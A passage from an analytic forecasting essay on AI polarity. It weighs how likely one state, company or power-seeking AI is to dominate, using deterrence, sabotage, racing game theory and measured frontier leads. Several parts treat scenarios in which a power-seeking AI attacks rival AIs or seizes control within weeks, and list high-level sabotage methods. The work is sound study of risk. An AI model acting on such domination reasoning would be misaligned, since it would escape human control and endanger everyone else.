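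An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because it might be the one attacked. Having several rivals also discourages a leader from attacking. If the leader had an independent 92% chance of disabling each of five rivals, it would have a 66% chance of disabling them all. The real chance might be closer to 92%, because one flaw could affect every rival and those furthest behind would be easiest to beat.

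The model leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a weaker AI has little to gain from concessions, because the stronger one could accept them and attack later. They think reliable agreements between the AIs would make a multipolar outcome more likely. But an agreement like the one in *AI 2027* would still leave one dominant actor.

The model is also of little use for predicting the behavior of human leaders, who may be less willing to attack than a power-seeking AI. A forecaster therefore needs the probability that the leader is a power-seeking AI before using the model to estimate the overall chance of domination.

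### Four links between a lead and domination

For one actor to dominate by getting ahead, its lead must be large enough, it must be able to turn the lead into dominance, its rivals must fail to block it, and it must use its advantage. In symbols:

P(leader dominates) = P(large enough lead) × P(it can yield dominance) × P(rivals fail to block it) × P(leader uses it)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier ones. If all four were 70% (an invented figure), their product would be 24%. The product of the first three, 34%, would be the chance that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

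People who expect the first superintelligence to bring world domination accept most of this chain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes their view that automated research makes a lead insurmountable and then produces weapons that can disarm everyone else. It also describes a second group, who expect AI to replace human workers without letting any one state control the others. This group could accept that one company or country will have a large lead and still consider domination very unlikely, because they doubt that the lead would be enough to dominate.

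The next table gives invented probabilities for a faster and a slower takeoff.

| Condition | Starting example | Faster takeoff | Slower takeoff | Why speed might matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead is large enough | 70% | 90% | 40% | The same lead in months is worth more progress |
| It can yield dominance | 70% | 70% | 70% | Mostly depends on weapons, factories and defences |
| Rivals fail to block it | 70% | 90% | 50% | Rivals have less time to notice and respond |
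| The leader uses it | 70% | 70% | 70% | Mostly depends on who the leader is |
| **Leader dominates** | **24%** | **40%** | **10%** | |

In this example, the chance of domination is four times as high in the faster takeoff. If we keep the starting figures for the lead and for blocking, the total is 8% when the other two are both 40%, and 40% when they are both 90%. What AI can do militarily and who controls it therefore matter about as much here as speed. Speed could also affect these two factors slightly. For instance, a leader that expects its advantage to disappear within weeks may be more willing to use it.

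Multiplying four separate averages can give the wrong answer because the conditions may share a cause. Suppose two kinds of future are equally likely, and each condition has a 90% chance of holding in one and a 50% chance in the other. The average for each condition is still 70%, and multiplying the four averages gives 24%, but the chance that all four hold is 36%. One condition can also make another less likely, since an obvious lead gives rivals more reason to block the leader. The calculation also leaves out domination through a treaty or a coalition.

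### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons might let rivals stop a leader from dominating even if its AI is far better than theirs. In an 80,000 Hours interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that a state can't fully impose its will on a rival that could still answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters Russia considers vital.

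To remove this threat, the leader would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or build missile defences that could stop them. Lalwani and Winter-Levy say that even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the stakes unchanged. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, there is a 40% chance that at least one survives. To have a 95% chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.5% chance against each.

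If a new sensor had a 95% chance of locating every submarine and a 5% chance of locating none, the attacker's leaders would have to accept a 5% chance of ruin. They would also have to trust that estimate, because they couldn't test a full first strike. Winter-Levy calls even an attack that a state believes is certain to succeed "a huge gamble".

Submarines are hard to find because radar barely works under water and the ocean is noisy. AI might pick out faint signals by combining data from thousands of sensors and underwater drones. Defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. AI is better suited to finding missile launchers on land, since satellites already collect more images than analysts can study. Yet cheap measures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster vehicles would make the launchers harder to track. Cyberattacks may be the most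 plausible way to undermine deterrence, because even a bunker 700 metres underground depends on digital networks to send orders.

A very fast takeoff weakens this argument. Winter-Levy says the crucial question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states adapt. Decoys are useful only if there is time to build them. Rivals could see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, but they might not notice that its AI had become much better at analysing intelligence the country already had. A fast takeoff could therefore leave them vulnerable before they knew they needed new defences.

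He adds that AI can't change the laws of physics, and that armed forces would still need to test new systems, rewrite their plans and rehearse an attack with no room for error. These institutional delays apply mainly to governments, because an AI acting on its own wouldn't have to persuade a president or retrain an army, though it could still lose the data centres and power stations it runs on. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a better reason to expect a multipolar outcome if takeoff lasts years and people remain in charge than if an AI seizes control within weeks.

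Deterrence also doesn't block every route to dominance. A country might outgrow the rest of the world economically, as in Davidson's model, without attacking anyone. Its rivals would have to decide whether to risk nuclear war over economic growth, and they might put off the decision until it was too late.

### Sabotage of rival projects

Rivals could also act before the leader's AI is powerful enough to threaten them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible methods, including cyberattacks, corrupting AI models, destroying data centres and cutting off the supply of chips.

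Sabotage keeps the world multipolar only if rivals notice the danger in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they would. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress may also come from new algorithms. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 because it needed much less hardware than they expected. A fast takeoff would leave less time to detect a breakthrough. A government that feared missing one might attack a harmless project, and each side might strike first because it expected the other to do so.

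*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers a similar objection from David Abecassis, who argued that AI systems doing all their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. A rival's chance of acting in time depends heavily on which estimate is right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival takes a median of three months to detect a project and act, with exponentially distributed delays. The rival would act in time in only 5% of cases if the project needed one week to reach superintelligence, 75% if it needed six months, and almost all if it needed two years.

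Even timely sabotage might not stop a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a developer could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or put computers underground. Threats of retaliation might also deter sabotage. They cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with that threat, China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also doubt that governments could agree on how much progress is too much, since each step towards superintelligence may look small.

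Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human help would be a usable warning sign. They also argue that today's data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that hardening a project against attack would slow it down. They think some of Wildeford and Delaney's comparisons with nuclear deterrence matter less because MAIM relies on stopping a project rather than punishing a country afterwards. For example, a saboteur can disable a dangerous data centre without knowing who launched an earlier attack.

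Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that the threat of attack might not stop countries from racing. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. This is a strong objection to MAIM as a way of keeping the peace. It matters less for the chance of domination, because an attack that destroys the leader's project blocks the leader even if the threat didn't deter it from racing.

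The effect of sabotage also depends on how long it delays the leader. If the leader is three months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, its rival gains a three-month lead. The former leader would then have to sabotage the rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a stable stand-off requires both sides to be able to see and sabotage each other's projects. If only one side can do this, that side can use sabotage to dominate.

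Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AI systems unsure of their rivals' strength. Uncertainty makes an attack less attractive to an AI that fears it may be behind. But this recommendation is in tension with the case for transparency, because governments that can't see each other's progress may attack too early, or fail to stop a project that is about to win. Transparency is probably more useful where governments can enforce an agreement, and uncertainty where no agreement is possible.

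### Whether states choose to race

The LessWrong forecast that gives a 17% chance of one nation dominating puts the chance that the leading project attempts domination at two-thirds. Whether a government races to build AGI depends partly on what it expects from winning. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

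The ranking changes if racing is dangerous enough. Suppose we subtract 2 points from both countries whenever either races, to reflect the risk of catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 2 points, less than the 3 for a mutual pause. But if the other country races, racing too gives 0 and pausing gives −2. Each country should therefore pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning would bring complete domination. If it wouldn't, losing is less frightening, because the losing countries might catch up or resist together.

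*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a model of two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, relative to the value of a safe win. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI.

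If P is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause alongside a pausing rival when:

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

It should pause even if its rival races when:

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

B measures the benefit of the extra speed, which is smaller when people are less certain about what it takes to build superintelligence. The table uses the paper's example, in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (B = 1.5). Each entry shows how bad losing control must be, compared with the value of a safe win, for the state to pause.

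| Front-runner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Front-runner pauses if rival pauses | Front-runner pauses even if rival races | Rival pauses if front-runner pauses | Rival pauses even if front-runner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 13.8 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, so C is 2. If they are evenly matched, each will pause if it expects the other to. If the front-runner has a 75% chance of winning, the weaker state races whatever the front-runner does, so the front-runner races too. At 90%, the front-runner pauses even though the weaker state still races, which raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. A government that is far ahead may therefore be willing to pause, while its rival sees the pause as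 its best chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level. In this example, that is clearly true only if C is below 1.6. Above 1.6, level states can also settle on a mutual pause if they trust each other. Either cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 or doubling the technological uncertainty lowers this threshold to 0.8. Governments that expect the winner to take everything therefore have more reason to race, so a belief that one state will dominate can help bring that about.

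The model does not directly include takeoff speed, though a faster takeoff could raise W by giving the loser less time to catch up. Its results depend on the paper's 15% risk, which is based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, and racing gave a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, C would have to reach 2.9 before two evenly matched states would consider a mutual pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, open letters and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks C is above 1.6. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The paper also models each state as a single decision-maker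 that chooses once, although a real government could race for a year, see an accident and change its mind.

In this model, one of the two states still wins after a successful moratorium. It wins safely, but each state's odds of winning are the same as if both had raced, and if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. To make the world multipolar, a pause would also have to change the balance between the states, for example by giving the weaker one time to catch up or by committing both to share their research.

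## How the spread of frontier AI since 2023 bears on the estimates

Bostrom's argument, Kokotajlo's threshold and the model of attack and defence all depend on how far ahead the leader is. Since 2023, researchers have been able to measure this with real AI systems, and most of the leads they have found are between a few weeks and ten months. Such short leads make a single winner much less likely if takeoff takes months or years, but they make little difference if it takes days. The measurements come from a period when people still did most AI research, and they cover only models that outsiders could test.

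### How long the best model stays the best

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. These 17 led for a median of about seven weeks.

These are the leads of individual models, but a company can stay ahead by releasing a better model of its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and its successor, o1, led for the next 98. OpenAI was therefore ahead for more than six months, and the company's lead is the one that matters for whether one company could dominate.

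Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference could be due to chance. In its June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with margins of error of several points, so it would be fairer to call the two companies level.

### How quickly others catch up

Some developers publish the parameters of their models, so anyone with enough computers can download and run these "open-weight" models. Closed models are available only on their developers' terms. The gap between the best open and closed models indicates how long a capability stays with a few companies.

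In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a different index. For each open model, it measures the time between the first public closed model to reach the same score and the open model's release. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap is therefore smallest on release day and grows until the next good open model appears.

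Measuring an open model's lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score can understate how long a leader had a capability to itself. By this measure, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind. Yet *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* points out that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they first did with this same Llama model. The longer figure is more relevant to a forecast about domination because it covers the whole time in which GPT-4's developer could have used its advantage against people who had only open models.

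*How far behind are open models* measures how long after a closed model first passes a given score on a test an open model does the same. Based on about 110 such measurements from 17 tests, the post estimates that open models are four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which probably explains much of the difference. The post suggests that the gap may be even wider in real work, because the big closed companies learn from more customers. But researchers often run open models through outside providers to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup there could make open models score lower on private tests than they should.

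The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also found a longer gap than Epoch did. In April 2026, it put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch's scores for this model are consistent with this, since it roughly equalled GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. Epoch's average gap is shorter partly because other open models, such as Kimi K2.6, did better. Epoch also estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing power to train V4 Pro as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative. If that is roughly right, followers can reach a given level with much less computing power than the leader needed, and it will be hard to keep a lead just by using more.

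### Gaps in cyber ability

The gap in hacking ability matters because cyberattacks are among the fastest ways to turn a lead into power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models; the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

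On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. AISI also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. If the pattern is real, followers are further behind on long operations that need planning than on short tasks, and a bid for domination would surely involve such operations.

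CAISI later found that another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks on software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest figure, dated 16 October 2026, which puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. At best, it would be roughly as capable as the closed models of April 2026. AISI saw two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make unusually large jumps in hacking ability that month, and it warned that the earlier gap can't be used to predict how soon open models will match them.

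A model six months behind can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A rival may not need to match the leader to deter it. This is a reason to lower both the estimated chance that a lead of a few months would be decisive and the estimated chance that somebody gets a longer one.

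### What short leads imply at each takeoff speed

The simple model used earlier for Bostrom's argument gives the chance that the front-runner finishes its takeoff before anyone else begins. His six historical cases had a median lead of 20 months. The next table replaces that median with three of the newer figures: Epoch's seven weeks at the top, its four-month average for open models, and CAISI's eight months.

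| Length of takeoff | Median lead of 7 weeks | Median lead of 4 months | Median lead of 8 months | Median lead of 20 months (Bostrom's cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 91% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 6 months | 8% | 35% | 59% | 81% |
| 2 years | practically 0% | 2% | 13% | 44% |

Someone who expects takeoff to last a week has almost no reason to change their estimate of how likely one actor is to dominate, since even a seven-week lead would be long by comparison. If they expect takeoff to last six months, they should lower that estimate a great deal.

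The choice of column depends on who counts as an actor. Several American companies are close to the frontier, so the gap between companies is probably weeks, or a few months when one of them does especially well. The best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gaps of three to eight months between them roughly indicate the American lead over China. If the US government merged the country's AI companies into one project, as it does in one ending of *AI 2027*, there would be fewer close rivals and the median lead would rise from weeks to months without any improvement in technology.

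All of this assumes that leads stay about as long as they are now. That could change if developers stopped learning from each other's papers, products and former employees, as they do today. If AI did nearly all of a company's research in secret, Kokotajlo's correction implies that the company's lead would stay the same length but represent more research. If AI made research 25 times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than eight years of ordinary research.

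If this had already begun, the gaps should be widening, but the evidence is mixed. Epoch's average gap rose from three months to four, and from 7 points to 8 on its index. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. But AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed over a year, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier on release than R1 had been. Even a clear widening could have another cause, such as the closed companies' larger budgets. A forecaster would learn more from the gap between the two leading companies, measured in the months after AI takes over most research at one of them.

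### The bottom edge of Kokotajlo's range

Epoch's four-month gap (0.33 years) is near the bottom of the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo thought enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in a soft takeoff. He considered takeoff speeds of 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, and a lead that short is enough only near the top of that range. The table gives the pace at which each measured gap would equal the thirty-year lead he considered decisive.

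| Measurement | Gap | In years | Pace needed (Industrial Revolution = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top (Epoch AI, June 2026) | 7 weeks | 0.13 | 224 |
| Best open model (Raschka, December 2026) | 93 days | 0.25 | 118 |
| Open models on average (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months | 0.33 | 90 |
| Hacking (AISI, July 2026) | 4–7 months | 0.33–0.58 | 51–90 |
| Hacking (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months | 0.50–0.58 | 51–60 |
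| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, April 2026) | 8 months | 0.67 | 45 |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models*, 2026) | 8–10 months | 0.67–0.83 | 36–45 |

The two smallest gaps would be enough only if progress were faster than the top of the range Kokotajlo assumed. The others would be enough if progress were in the faster half of his range or a little below it, provided they lasted until progress had sped up.

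His correction makes that condition hard to meet. By the equation used earlier, if progress becomes 100 times faster and the leader finds half of its new ideas itself, a four-month lead shrinks to about twelve days. To keep the 3.6 months it needs, the leader would have to find about 98% of its new ideas itself. If it started with an eight-month lead, about 83% would be enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether one uses Epoch's figure or CAISI's, which come from different ways of measuring the same period.

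### Models the public can't use

Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its latest frontier model for six weeks to improve protection against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

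Six weeks is almost as long as the median model's time at the top of Epoch's index, so a delay like this could hide a lead as long as the public ones. If Anthropic has a finished model and uses it for its own research, its real lead is longer than outsiders can see, but if it has stopped work on the model, its rivals have six weeks to catch up and it could lose its lead. Johnson describes a delayed release, while Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* (2026) presents the decision as a slowdown in development. A forecaster would need to know which it is before deciding whether the news makes one dominant actor more or less likely.

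The comparison omits some systems. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score on the index.

Counting unreleased models widens the measured gap only if the leader holds its models back for longer than its followers do. For example, if closed companies finish their models three months before release and open developers finish theirs one month before, a four-month gap between releases means a six-month gap between finished models. If both waited three months, the gap between finished models would also be four months.

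Withholding a leading model could also slow the followers down, because other developers could not train their own models partly on its answers. If several leading companies withheld their best systems, they might widen their lead over everyone else while staying about level with each other, which would leave fewer powerful actors but still more than one.

### What halving the odds means

The Metaculus forecast for one AI system producing most of the world's output fell from 50% to 33% by November 2025. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 33% means odds of about 1 to 2, so the odds halved. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds:

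New odds = old odds × P(evidence | unipolar) / P(evidence | multipolar)

Evidence that is twice as likely in a world heading for a multipolar outcome as in one heading for a unipolar outcome should halve the odds of a unipolar outcome. For example, if a forecaster thought there was an 80% chance of seeing leads this short in a world heading for a multipolar outcome and a 40% chance in one heading for a unipolar outcome, they should lower their probability of a unipolar outcome from 50% to 33%. The same evidence should lower a starting probability of 80% to 67%, and one of 20% to 11%.

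There is no sign that Metaculus forecasters reasoned this way. There were only a few dozen of them, so a few newcomers could have moved the median, and Metaculus gives no reason for the change. The 50% figure may date from before or after DeepSeek released R1, so the timing doesn't explain the change either. The timings in *How far behind are open models* imply that the gap grew during most of the period in which the forecast could have fallen.

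The factor of two is also unlikely to suit every takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, a lead of a few weeks would be enough for one actor to win, so short leads are almost as likely before a fast takeoff with one winner as before one with several. In the invented example from the beginning, suppose we leave the 80% for fast takeoff unchanged and halve the odds for moderate and slow takeoff. The chance of a unipolar outcome then falls from 40% to 25% for moderate takeoff, from 10% to 5% for slow takeoff, and from 39% to 30% overall.

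However, AI also progressed rapidly during the years when leads were short. A forecaster might therefore move fifteen percentage points of probability away from slow takeoff, ten to fast and five to moderate, which would bring the total back up to 39%. Because a forecaster could account for both developments and end up with the same total as before, there is good reason to ask for estimates at each speed as well as the total.

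Halving the odds of every published estimate would be a mistake. Anthis confirmed his 75% in March 2026, when he could already have taken the spread of AI into account, so halving its odds might count the same evidence twice. Kokotajlo's 30% is from 2019, before any of this evidence, but he has withdrawn the argument behind it.

### Who has changed their mind, and why

Few people with published views on polarity seem to have revised them because of DeepSeek, open models or the rapid changes in which company leads. Kokotajlo's correction came in 2021, before GPT-4, and Anthis raised his probability because he expected AGI sooner. MIRI's essay on *AI 2027* cites how close the leading companies are to each other, but still treats the race ending as the only realistic one.

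Davidson came to see concentration as slightly more likely in his exchange with Kokotajlo because of how fast very capable AI might build factories and robots. The short leads measured since 2023 are not evidence for or against that reason.

Restricted release has also persuaded some writers that the frontier will become more exclusive. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* points out that a leaked mathematical breakthrough, such as a way to break common encryption, can be used almost immediately, while stolen plans for an atomic bomb take years to use. But it argues that AI companies have an advantage the Manhattan Project lacked, because people can't make these discoveries without the AI, and so the "doing" effectively "belongs to the machine". If that is right, a company can stop others from repeating a discovery by keeping the model to itself.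 The argument supports longer leads for whoever has the best models, but the essay doesn't forecast how many companies or states that will be.

The essay also repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's claim that he had "specific information" about major cryptographic breakthroughs inside the AI companies. He thought these were harmless but took rumours of dangerous ones seriously. The fears proved unfounded when Anthropic published its results on 30 November. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the company had found a surprising attack on lattice-based encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, but the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

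Rumours of a secret advantage are thus poor evidence that anybody has one. In this episode, Anthropic gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government before publishing. If a company made a discovery that could disarm its rivals and handled it the same way, its government would know before other companies or countries did, and could take control of the discovery while the lead still existed.
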